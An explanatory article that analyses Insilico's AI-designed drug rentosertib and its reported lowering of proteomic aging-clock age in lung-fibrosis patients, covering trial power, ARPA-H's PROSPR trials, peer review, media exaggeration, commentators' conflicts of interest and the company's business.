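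A team at Mount Sinai in New York plans to test exercise, rapamycin and spermidine, a compound found in some foods, in a 12-month trial of 200 people. The trial's main measures include aerobic fitness, cognitive speed and immune function. Exercise alone improves fitness, so the result will be hard to interpret unless the comparison group exercises just as much.

By the same formula, a one-year function trial with 100 people in each of two arms has 90% power to detect a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect. A drug that only slowed decline would almost certainly fail in such a trial. If untreated people lose 0.1 standard deviations of function in a year and the drug halves that loss, detecting the difference of 0.05 would take about 8,400 people per arm. One-year function trials are therefore suited to finding drugs that improve function, and a negative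 result would be very weak evidence that a drug doesn't slow aging.

Kritchevsky prefers a deficit accumulation index, which adds up a person's health problems of all kinds, so it can respond whichever disease or disability comes first. The lifestyle program tested in the Look AHEAD trial changed the index during eight years of treatment, and the difference persisted for another eight. The index is therefore a good compromise between testing function and waiting for major diseases, although people may disagree about whether mild hearing loss should count as much as heart failure.

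Nicholas Schork of the HonorHealth Research Institute suggested setting a threshold for a meaningful response in advance and combining many single-person experiments, each comparing one participant's results with and without a treatment over time. This design suits a treatment whose effects appear quickly and fade when it stops, but not a drug that delays dementia by three years, because the same person cannot be followed through those years both with and without the drug. In a separate paper on geroprotector trials, Schork and his colleagues asked whether clocks should be primary or secondary endpoints. For now, secondary is the better choice, because the primary endpoint determines how large a trial must be and whether it succeeds.

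### ARPA-H's program

PROSPR, the ARPA-H program, is trying to build better measures while testing drugs. In February 2026 it awarded contracts to seven teams, four from universities and three from biotech companies. Brack told Leslie that the aim was to "build the train tracks" for phase 3 trials, so researchers would not have to wait 20 years for an answer.

The largest trial whose plans are public is VITAL-H. It will enroll 726 adults in their sixties and compare rapamycin, dapagliflozin (an SGLT2 inhibitor) and semaglutide with a placebo, according to UT San Antonio, which will receive up to $38 million over five years to run it. Participants will take one pill a day, wear a ring that tracks sleep and activity, and attend sessions that test the five parts of intrinsic capacity. When the university announced the award, it planned to start enrolling the following year, probably 2027.

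With about 180 people per arm, VITAL-H could detect a difference of roughly 0.34 standard deviations between one drug and placebo. An effect that large may be hard to produce in healthy people in their sixties, many of whom already score near the top on simple tests of walking and memory. ARPA-H's own expert group favored people in early decline, who have more room to improve. People on semaglutide may also notice their weight loss and guess that they aren't on the placebo.

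VITAL-H's investigators also hope to persuade the FDA to accept intrinsic capacity as an endpoint. Testing a drug and a measure together makes a null result hard to interpret, because the drug may not work or the score may not detect its effect. The choice of semaglutide and dapagliflozin helps, because both reduce cardiovascular risk in some patients. If the score didn't improve with either drug, it would look like a poor measure of health.

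A smaller trial will test censavudine, a drug developed for HIV. It blocks the enzyme that lets certain stretches of DNA copy themselves around the genome, a process that may contribute to aging. Brown University (2026) says the trial will aim to enroll at least 200 healthy adults aged 60 to 65, treat them for 48 weeks and measure intrinsic capacity along with molecular markers of aging. The team will first test long-term treatment in mice. As of July, the program was still preclinical, as was TOR-101, a Cambrian Bio drug meant to keep rapamycin's benefits while suppressing the immune system less.

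Other PROSPR teams are working mainly on measurement. One, from Stanford University, the Buck Institute and elsewhere, wants to develop a score that predicts death, disease and hospital stays over the next 20 years, and a home test kit. John Newman, a member of the team, called the goal "the blood pressure of aging". Barzilai belongs to another team, which will search for biomarkers in samples from trials of four existing drugs, including metformin and rapamycin, and from a test of calorie restriction.

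ARPA-H's whole program costs almost as much as three TAME trials. The agency is betting that a good measure would make every later trial cheaper, and it could well be right. But it would still take a trial that counts diseases or deaths to show that changing the measure with a drug changes people's health. Barzilai's search can sensibly save money by using trials that have already finished, but it won't replace a TAME-sized trial if those trials were too short or too small to record many outcomes.

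Most of the drugs closest to large trials are already on the market, which could lower the cost of testing them. Penzenstadler pointed out that an international guideline, ICH E19, lets companies collect less safety data on drugs whose risks are well known. Insilico couldn't do this with rentosertib because it is a new drug with a liver problem that nobody yet understands.

### The next rentosertib study

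Öz notes that the rentosertib findings need larger and longer studies, including some in people without IPF. Two linked trials would settle most of the questions that data from the 42 patients left open.

One trial would enroll people without IPF or any other serious lung disease and randomly assign them to rentosertib or a placebo. A fall in predicted age could not then come from healing scarred lungs. About 60 people per arm would be enough to detect a three-year effect under the assumptions above, plus extra for dropouts. At VITAL-H's cost per participant, a trial of 118 people would cost about $6 million.

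The liver risk makes it hard to justify enrolling healthy people. Older adults in early functional decline would have more to gain, and the investigators could test their livers often and stop treatment early. Insilico might also get early evidence cheaply from its phase 1 trial of 78 healthy volunteers. If it still has their blood, and their consent allows protein analysis, it could run the aging clocks on those samples before giving the drug to anyone new. Phase 1 volunteers take a drug only briefly, but the effect reported in IPF patients appeared within four weeks.

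The other trial would enroll people with IPF and compare rentosertib with another antifibrotic drug. Nerandomilast is a practical choice because doctors could add either drug to a patient's existing treatment. If rentosertib lowered the clocks' age estimates much more than nerandomilast did for the same improvement in breathing, it would probably be acting beyond the lungs. Stored blood from the phase 3 lung trial would be valuable but not sufficient, because a placebo group can't provide this comparison.

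Insilico should register its choice of clock, regimen and blood draw before either trial begins, to remove the suspicion that the result was the luckiest of 54 comparisons. This would also save money, because testing all 54 with a strict correction would roughly double the required size, from 59 people per arm to about 118. The obvious regimen is 30 mg twice daily, since it gave the most consistent clock results and the aim is to see whether they recur. Phase 3 uses once-daily dosing, however, so a success would leave Insilico with one regimen for aging and another for pulmonary fibrosis. An extra once-daily arm would therefore be worth paying for.

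The trials should also use several kinds of clock, including epigenetic clocks and clocks based on routine blood chemistry, which are less likely to share the proteomic clocks' errors. Zhavoronkov told the reviewers that combining different kinds of clock in future trials might make the conclusions more robust.

Tissue samples would test the proposed mechanism more directly. In *REPROGRAM*, a study listed in the public trial registry ISRCTN under the condition "Ageing", healthy older volunteers take metformin, spermidine or fisetin for three weeks while researchers count senescent cells in biopsies of their fat. The lack of a placebo group badly weakens the study, but the same biopsies in a placebo-controlled rentosertib trial would show whether the drug affects senescent cells outside the lung.

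Longer follow-up is needed because a quick shift in the blood and a slower rate of aging look the same at week 4. In a simple model, the drug's effect on predicted age after *t* years of treatment is:

difference from placebo = *s* + *r* × *t*

Here *s* is a shift that appears within weeks, perhaps because inflammation falls, and *r* is the amount of aging avoided each year. If *s* is three years and *r* is 0.2, the difference is about three years after a month and 3.4 years after two years. When treatment stops, *s* should disappear within weeks or months. The 0.4 years of aging that the drug prevented should remain, but no difference would remain if the drug had only calmed inflammation.

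Measuring people after they stop the drug therefore separates the two effects, even for a geroprotector that works only while people take it. The investigators should do this in the people without IPF, since stopping an effective drug could let lung scarring resume. But detecting an effect as small as 0.4 years would take a much larger trial, with about 3,300 people per arm. A two-year trial of 120 people could show whether the early drop lasts and whether it disappears after treatment ends. It could also detect a very large lasting effect, but it would miss a drug that slowed aging by a fifth.

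For that reason, the investigators should also measure strength, walking and cognition, and follow participants for years afterward to record illnesses. They should take blood from people who quit early, on the day they quit if possible. Missing patients were a serious weakness of the first analysis, and including everyone who took a dose would mostly remove it.

Zhavoronkov accepted that any definite claim about aging requires dedicated studies in people without IPF. He told the reviewers he intended to do follow-up work but named no registered trial in that group. Insilico's phase 3 trial in China and its phase 2a trial in the United States are both for people with IPF.

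## How Insilico, other companies and researchers responded

Insilico announced the clock result on September 7, 2026, the day *Nature Biotechnology* published it. During peer review, Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, had withdrawn or softened most of the paper's original claims about aging in people, but the company's announcement brought some of them back.

### From age reversal to a trial blueprint

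The manuscript went first to *Nature*, where one referee wrote that it did not "convincingly demonstrate" a viable way to extend human life. When Zhavoronkov moved it to *Nature Biotechnology*, he included a reply conceding that rentosertib was a candidate geroprotector that needed more validation. But in the same letter, he called the study "the first demonstration" that a drug designed around the hallmarks of aging had geroprotective effects in humans.

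The new reviewers disagreed about how much more had to change. One found the case from earlier laboratory work compelling, valued the paper as a real-world test of aging biomarkers and asked only for minor edits. Others thought the team still couldn't distinguish slower aging from the effects of treating the lung disease. The editors wanted the paper to concentrate on its method, which seems to have settled the disagreement. Zhavoronkov told the reviewers he had turned "a report on clinical age reversal" into a template for designing trials. He replaced a diagram of TNIK's biology at the front of the paper with one showing the proposed route from a disease trial to an aging study. He also cut the text from about 6,300 words to 5,600, even though the team had added several analyses.

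One reviewer wrote, approvingly, that the authors had met the concerns "mainly by backtracking on their claims". Peer review worked here, but the published title still goes a little too far. It presents the study as support for "simultaneous geroprotective assessment", meaning that a company can judge a drug's effect on aging while testing it against a disease. The team showed that a company can collect clock data during a disease trial, but the reviewers doubted whether anyone can judge an effect on aging from such data.

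### Three to four years, and up to six

Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能AI创新药Rentosertib展现抗衰潜力* (2026), the Chinese version of the announcement, has a headline that translates roughly as "six aging clocks unanimously confirm clinical biological-age reversal". The authors had agreed to a reviewer's request to stop using "confirm" for the drug's effect on senescent cells. The Chinese headline also omits "predicted", the word that distinguishes a clock's output from a patient's condition. The patent firm Marks & Clerk kept that word in its summary of the announcement.

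Insilico said the drug reversed biological age by three to four years, and by up to six on one clock. The Next Web pointed out that this was the top of the range rather than its center. The best-known figures, for week 4, range from 2.71 to 3.46 years, so "about three years" would have been a fairer summary.

TechSpot's *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* (2026) agrees with Öz that those figures describe patients who took 60 mg once daily. It adds that the figures come from the four chronological clocks, and that the two mortality clocks showed no significant change in this group. Zhavoronkov had told the reviewers the same about the mortality clocks, so The Next Web, which names 30 mg twice daily, is probably wrong.

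All six clocks pointed the same way overall, most consistently in the group taking 30 mg twice daily. The finding that patients became about three years younger came from a different group, in which only the four chronological clocks showed a clear drop. Each group had about 11 people. People usually repeat the two results together, which can suggest that all six clocks found a three-year reversal.

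The six-year figure is weaker still, because it is the largest of many. At week 4 the team had 18 comparisons to choose from, one for each of the six clocks in each of the three regimens. Suppose the drug truly lowered every reading by three years, and readings drift by three years (one standard deviation) between blood draws for unrelated reasons. The standard error of each comparison is then about 1.3 years. The largest of 18 independent results lands, on average, 1.82 standard errors above the truth:

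3 + 1.82 × 1.3 ≈ 5.4 years

The clocks overlap, so the real inflation would be smaller than this. Even so, one clock could show a drop of nearly six years if the drug's true effect were much smaller.

Insilico's executives went further in person. *Insilico's co-CEO hopes 'we might have a chance to stop biological aging'* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Feng Ren, co-CEO with Zhavoronkov, at a business forum in Macau the day after publication. Ren hedged with "might", but the study provides no evidence that aging can be stopped. In July the company had warned that its laboratory results did not make rentosertib an anti-aging therapy. The September data are a real advance because they came from people, but they don't make rentosertib an anti-aging therapy either.

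### Twenty-five billion years of life

Zhavoronkov has said that three extra years for everyone would add up to 25 billion years of life. The multiplication is correct:

3 years × 8.3 billion people ≈ 25 billion years

He told The Next Web that this was more lifetimes than humanity had lost in all its wars. It comes to about 330 million lifetimes of 75 years each. Common estimates of total war deaths range from 150 million to a billion, so the comparison may or may not hold.

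His claim was conditional, and he is right that a drug that gave everyone three more years of life would be worth an enormous amount. But the clock result was also roughly three years, so the two figures are easy to confuse. Even under generous assumptions, a one-year change on the clock doesn't translate into one more year of life.

Take a typical 67-year-old in a rich country, with a 1.7% risk of dying within the year and about 17.5 years left to live. Suppose a drug permanently gave this person the death risk of someone three years younger at every later age. The gain in life expectancy would be roughly:

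3 × (1 − 0.017 × 17.5) ≈ 2.1 years

It falls short of three because some people die between 64 and 67, so those who reach 67 can expect to live to a slightly older age. The estimate also requires the effect to last for life, and nobody has watched it for more than 12 weeks. Suppose instead that the drug cut the risk of death by 31%, the figure that long-term studies of clocks would imply for a three-year drop, but only for those 12 weeks:

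0.017 × 0.31 × (12/52) × 17.5 ≈ 0.021 years

That is about eight days. Even this estimate assumes that lowering a clock's reading lowers the risk of death, which no trial has shown, and that the drug would do in healthy people what it did in people with IPF. The 25 billion figure also assumes that everyone on Earth, including children, would take the drug despite the risk to the liver.

### What the headlines claimed

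The boldest headlines, such as The News International's *AI-designed drug also slowed biological aging, study finds* (2026), said the drug slowed aging, which the study could not have measured. Even a complete stop to aging would not have shown up on these clocks within 12 weeks. "Reversed" does describe a change of the size the clocks showed, though it treats a clock's reading as the patient's actual age. The Star's *Early data indicates an AI-generated drug could slow ageing* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, also used "slow" but hedged it with "could".

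TechSpot was more careful, writing that the drug "appeared to make patients biologically younger." The headline of O'Sullivan (2026), *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial*, is accurate, but the article describes a "reversal of predicted biological aging" and counts all 42 people as taking the drug, although some took a placebo. Öz came closest to what the team measured by writing that the drug made patients' blood look younger. She also noted that several of the study's authors work for Insilico and that nobody can yet call rentosertib an anti-aging drug.

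Most of the coverage mentioned, below the headline, that everyone in the study had a lung disease, which was the study's main weakness.

Reporters also disagreed about whether the aging result was an accident. The News International called it a "second effect no one was fully testing for". Zhavoronkov told the *New York Times* that Insilico had designed the drug partly to extend life, and Garth wrote that the company had built aging into the program from the start. Neither account fits the record well, because the company clearly had aging in mind but hadn't set up the test it eventually reported.

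The Star and The News International give the number of patients as 43, not 42. LiYuan (2026) explains the difference in *不可逆的人类衰老，快被 AI 破解了*, an article from the Chinese technology site GeekPark. The researchers asked the 55 patients who completed the trial for consent to the protein analysis. Forty-three agreed, but the team dropped one whose week 12 data were missing.

This accounts for all 29 of the people missing from the clock analysis:

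16 did not complete + 12 did not consent + 1 lacked data = 29

The 16 are the bigger worry, and presumably include the seven who stopped because of liver toxicity. The other 12 may matter too, because if the researchers asked for consent only after treatment ended, these patients already knew how they had fared before they decided.

### Who commented, and their ties

Many of the experts who praised the study had some connection to it. Vadim Gladyshev of Harvard Medical School, who helped build one of the six clocks, told the *New York Times* that it was the first to show "very clearly, that predicted biological age can be reduced". That seems to conflict with Sehgal and colleagues' count of 13 earlier treatments that significantly lowered clock readings, though he may have meant only protein clocks or placebo-controlled drug trials. Gladyshev, who also co-wrote the commentary on what should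 count as reversing biological age, knows that much evidence is still missing. He said that the sample was small, that clocks are not always reliable and that the effect might be limited to people with IPF.

Ludger Goeminne, who developed OrganAge with Gladyshev, and Jing-Dong Jackie Han of Peking University, whose group built PAOPAC, also commented publicly. They know better than anyone how their clocks behave, but they also had a legitimate professional interest in seeing them work in a drug trial, so their support isn't an independent check.

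Michael Levitt, the Nobel laureate who found the clocks' agreement convincing, co-wrote a 2023 paper with Insilico's leaders Zhavoronkov and Ren on using AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's software for predicting protein structures, to find a possible drug for liver cancer. He overstated how independent the clocks were. Marks & Clerk also quotes him as saying that he wants to see "the experiment in healthy volunteers" next, a more useful remark that received less attention.

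Evelyne Bischof, a professor of medicine at Tel Aviv University who specializes in longevity, told the *New York Times* that researchers would use these methods in future trials. She and Zhavoronkov co-wrote a 2021 article on artificial intelligence in longevity medicine. Her comment supports the blueprint but doesn't settle whether the drug affects aging, which the paper also left unresolved.

Few people with no apparent ties to Insilico have commented by name. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has written a book on healthy aging, called the drug encouraging but told the *New York Times* that there was no definitive trial yet. Two American doctors who said they were not involved gave similar views to *Medical News Today*, in interviews quoted in O'Sullivan's article. Dung Trinh, an internist in California, found the agreement among the clocks intriguing but said the changes might come from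 improvement in the lung disease. Zeeshan Khan, who heads geriatric medicine at a New Jersey hospital, said that what ultimately matters is whether patients live healthier and more functional lives.

These are sensible reactions, but none of the three is known for building or testing aging clocks. As of early December 2026, no independent clock specialist seems to have publicly assessed the study under their own name. The most probing outside criticism still comes from the anonymous reviewers. Specialists could add to it fairly easily, because the data and software are public. The Next Web described this openness as arguably the more interesting result, and the age figure as "a hypothesis with a sample size of 42".

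Rival longevity companies have said little or nothing publicly. The closest to an industry response came from Kelvin Loh, chief healthcare officer of the insurer AIA, who spoke at the same forum as Ren. Loh said he was sure medicine would extend life, but that "we may not cure aging", Vincent reported. AIA will have to pay for longer lives whether or not rentosertib contributes to them, so Loh has less reason than Insilico to be excited about one drug.

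### Disease programs that pay for longevity research

Aging is Zhavoronkov's oldest interest. LiYuan describes a 2016 project in which his team trained neural networks on more than 60,000 health checkups to estimate age from 41 routine measurements, with an average error of about 5.5 years. Zhavoronkov, who says he publishes a paper every six days, told GeekPark that the rentosertib study was the most important paper of his life.

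Insilico plans to develop "dual-purpose" drugs. Each treats a disease that regulators recognize and has a target that also plays some part in aging. The company describes most of its 40-plus programs this way, while Zhavoronkov told GeekPark that at least half of about 40 were related to aging in some way.

If a loose link to aging is enough, that many programs would qualify almost automatically. Pun and colleagues found such links for 145 of their 300 top-ranked genes (48%), so a company that chose targets from such a list without considering longevity could still describe about half of them as dual-purpose. The label would be more informative if Insilico said which programs have evidence from animals or people that the drug affects aging as well as the disease.

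Insilico's work on diseases funds the company. It develops a molecule to an early stage and often sells the rights to a larger company. LiYuan lists Sanofi, which signed a $1.2 billion research deal in 2022, along with Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and several others. Insilico went public in Hong Kong at the end of 2025 and had revenue of about $106 million in the first half of 2026. It earned that revenue before the clock result and without selling rentosertib, which no regulator has approved.

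The company has also set up a longevity board and is building software for other aging researchers. In September it released LongevityBench, a test of how well AI models reason about the biology of aging, and a set of small language models trained on aging data. Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能联合团队开源 AI 长寿研究工具包* (2026) links the project to the AI company Liquid AI, the Buck Institute and Harvard Medical School. Four days later, Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能达成数千万美元AI模型共建合作* (2026) announced a deal with an unnamed AI laboratory, worth tens of millions of dollars, to build and sell biology models. This business needs no drug approval, so a reputation for aging research could bring in money long before an aging drug does.

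### What the result adds to the plan

The clock study gives Insilico its first human data linking one of its drugs to a measure of aging. Insilico can also use the same method to compare several of its drugs, because the software it released runs all six clocks through a single interface. A drug that lowered the clocks' age estimates in patients with one disease would prove little. It would be more interesting if one drug lowered them across several unrelated diseases while other drugs that treated those diseases equally well did not.

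Marks & Clerk argues that the dual-purpose approach avoids the problem that aging is not a diagnosable disease. The approach does let a company test a drug in people and pay for its development without an aging indication, but the approved label would still cover only the disease. The firm hopes that results from many such drugs could eventually justify trials in healthy people, which is plausible if the companies also collect outcomes that matter to patients.

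Rentosertib has a clear advantage over metformin and other off-patent drugs because Insilico owns it and would profit from a good result. However, patents generally last 20 years from filing, and a trial that counts diseases or deaths could take up a third of that time.

Further research on rentosertib as an aging drug depends on the phase 3 trial in lung disease. If that trial fails, Insilico will probably have no approved drug to study further, and few investors would pay for a large aging trial of a molecule that had just failed in its main disease. A failure could still help explain the biological-age result. If the company applied aging clocks to blood samples from phase 3 and found that patients' estimated biological age fell while their breathing got no better, it would be less convincing to attribute the drop to treating the lungs, although a general reduction in inflammation could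 still explain it.

If phase 3 succeeds and rentosertib is approved, people could start seeking it as an aging drug before there is evidence that it works as one. Doctors in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for uses not on its label, and some already prescribe rapamycin for longevity. Insilico could not advertise rentosertib for aging, but headlines like September's might create demand without advertising. Off-label use would increase sales but make research harder, since people who can already get a drug have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

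Price would limit this demand at first. Nintedanib's US list price is more than $100,000 a year, and a new IPF drug would probably cost a similar amount. Insurers may pay that to treat a fatal disease but are very unlikely to pay it to treat aging in a healthy 65-year-old. To sell rentosertib widely for aging, Insilico would have to charge far less, and it would then struggle to keep the higher price for IPF patients taking the same tablets.

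### The share price

Insilico's shares had risen 11% by September 9, two days after the announcement, according to Vincent. It's unclear from such a short-term rise how much the clock study contributed, especially since Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能获纳入香港交易所科技100指数* (2026) had announced on September 3 that the shares would join the Hong Kong exchange's Tech 100 index. Funds that track the index have to buy shares in companies that join it.

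The start of phase 3 treatment is a less likely cause. Insilico Medicine announced the first dose on the evening of September 9, US time, about 13 hours after *Fortune* published the 11% figure. Investors may have expected it, because the company had announced the trial in July. The trial matters much more to the company's value than the clocks do, since it could lead to an approved drug.

### Still no trial in people without IPF

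Levitt asked for a study of healthy volunteers, and eWeek's *An AI-Generated Drug Was Built for Lung Disease* also argued that one would help separate an effect on aging from the treatment of fibrosis. As of early December 2026, Insilico does not appear to have announced a rentosertib trial in anyone without IPF. Part of the explanation, according to Marks & Clerk, is that companies rarely enroll healthy people after the first safety studies.

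Insilico did start a different trial in healthy adults that autumn. Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成AI驱动的非鸦片类止痛候选药物ISM9528探索性试验首例人体给药* (2026), a notice to the Hong Kong exchange dated November 17, reports the first human dose of ISM9528, a non-opioid painkiller. The company had selected the molecule four months earlier. The trial will examine safety and how the body handles the drug, and the notice mentions no aging measurements. On December 3, Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成ISM9528首次人体临床给药* (2026) reported that Zhavoronkov had taken part as a healthy subject.

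Insilico can therefore get a new drug into healthy people quickly. An aging trial of rentosertib would be longer and riskier, but the smallest useful version would cost roughly $6 million, about 6% of what the company took in during the first half of 2026.
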